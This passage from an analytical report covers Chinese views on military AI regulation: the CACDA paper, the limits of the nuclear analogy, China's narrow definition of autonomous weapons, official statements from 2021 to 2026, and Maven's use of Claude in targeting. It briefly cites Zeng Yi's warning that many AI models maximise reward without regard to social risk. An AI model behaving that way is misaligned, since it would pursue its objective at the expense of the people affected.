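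It nonetheless wrote that a legal framework for military AI was "urgently needed". Most of what follows in the paper is a list of questions. Some are practical, such as whether the manufacturer or the user answers for unlawful damage, and how a machine should tell combatants from civilians. Others, such as whether war robots should receive humane treatment, were much further from any decision a government faced in 2019. The proposals are modest: confidence-building measures, self-restraint, discussion of possible scenarios, and cooperation under the United Nations. CACDA did not propose a ban or a method of inspection.

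Its discussion of ethics drew on Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned that many AI models maximise reward without accounting for the risks to society. Zeng had also compared more than 40 sets of ethical guidelines and found that none covered more than 65 per cent of the others. He concluded that a single code was both difficult and unnecessary, and that countries should coordinate their standards instead. Coordination may be enough for commercial products, but it works less well for weapons, because a country that accepts tighter limits than its opponent has to trust that it will not suffer for doing so.

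CACDA also borrowed Payne's judgment that norms would probably follow the technology and law would come later still. In his 2006 essay, Teng had drawn the opposite lesson from nuclear history, that rules should come early. He is not known to have applied this argument to AI, though it could easily be extended.

Nuclear history may not be a good guide to AI. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) criticised scholars and officials who treat AI and nuclear technology simply as disruptive technologies and overlook how differently they work. They also criticised the habit of seeing American and Chinese competition over AI as a replay of the Cold War, which leaves out everyone else. Their criticism is persuasive. A nuclear weapon needs scarce material that inspectors can measure, while anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it. Private companies also build the leading models, whereas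 no company ever owned a nuclear arsenal. The comparison is still useful where AI affects nuclear weapons, for example in early warning or in finding an opponent's missiles.

### The official position

On 13 December 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on military AI to a conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper urged governments not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. Zhu Rongsheng (2021) grouped it with similar documents in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*. NATO had adopted an AI strategy that October, and a US Defense Department unit had issued guidelines on responsible AI in November.

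How much that commits China to depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2018 Chinese diplomats proposed a narrow one, covering only weapons that operate without any human intervention and cannot be stopped once started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside the definition, so China could support a ban and still build the drone.

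The government's arms-control white paper of 27 November 2025 has a separate chapter on emerging fields, covering outer space, cyberspace and AI. This officially made AI part of arms control, alongside the subject of Teng's best-known early essay.

The Defence Ministry addressed the subject more sharply on 11 March 2026, when a journalist asked its spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, and about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang objected to letting AI influence war decisions too much and to giving algorithms power over life and death, which he said eroded ethics and responsibility in war. He also accused Washington, in effect, of using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. The bilingual text, reposted on Tencent News as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026), has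 an English headline in favour of "human primacy" and against "technological runaway".

The war in Iran shows that a general call for human control settles little. Chen Zishuai and Li Jing (2026), in *从俄乌冲突到美以伊战火,AI军事化何以成为全球新隐忧?*, collected Western press reports about Maven, an American intelligence platform that includes Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to the Washington Post, the system located and ranked targets in real time. A person familiar with Anthropic's military work told NBC that Claude mainly helped analysts sort intelligence and did not directly recommend targets. In either case, an officer could approve each strike, and a government could truthfully say that a human had decided. But an officer who receives a ranked list may approve it with little thought, a tendency known as automation bias, which Chen and Li also raise. Jiang's objection to AI having too much influence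 addresses the right problem, but he did not say how much influence would be too much.

It is also unclear how far China follows its own advice. An analyst named O'Donnell told Euronews (2026) that China would probably stop short of fully autonomous weapons because its government has so often stressed human control. That is weak evidence, since official statements are easy to make and China's definition of full autonomy gives it so much latitude. O'Donnell also said there was very little reliable public information about the PLA's use of AI, and that China had displayed drones able to coordinate their own attack decisions.

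Teng has no known position on human control, the pursuit of military advantage through AI or the rules AI needs, so none of this can be compared with his views point by point. His past writing is a poor basis for guessing them, because it was close to the official line on missile defence but, in his editors' view, partly differed from it on space.

### Teng's post in late 2026

Teng's current title is also uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment profile lists him as director of American studies at CIIS, but it is undated and probably old, since his colleague Shen Yamei seems to have taken over the department by about 2022. He joined the navy in 1979, so he is probably in his mid-sixties, past the age when most Chinese officials retire. Chinese institutes often keep senior researchers on after that age, however, so he may not have left. His last known public statement with a firm date is the June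 2022 interview on Taiwan. No appearance in 2026 is known, nor is any announcement that he has retired from CIIS.
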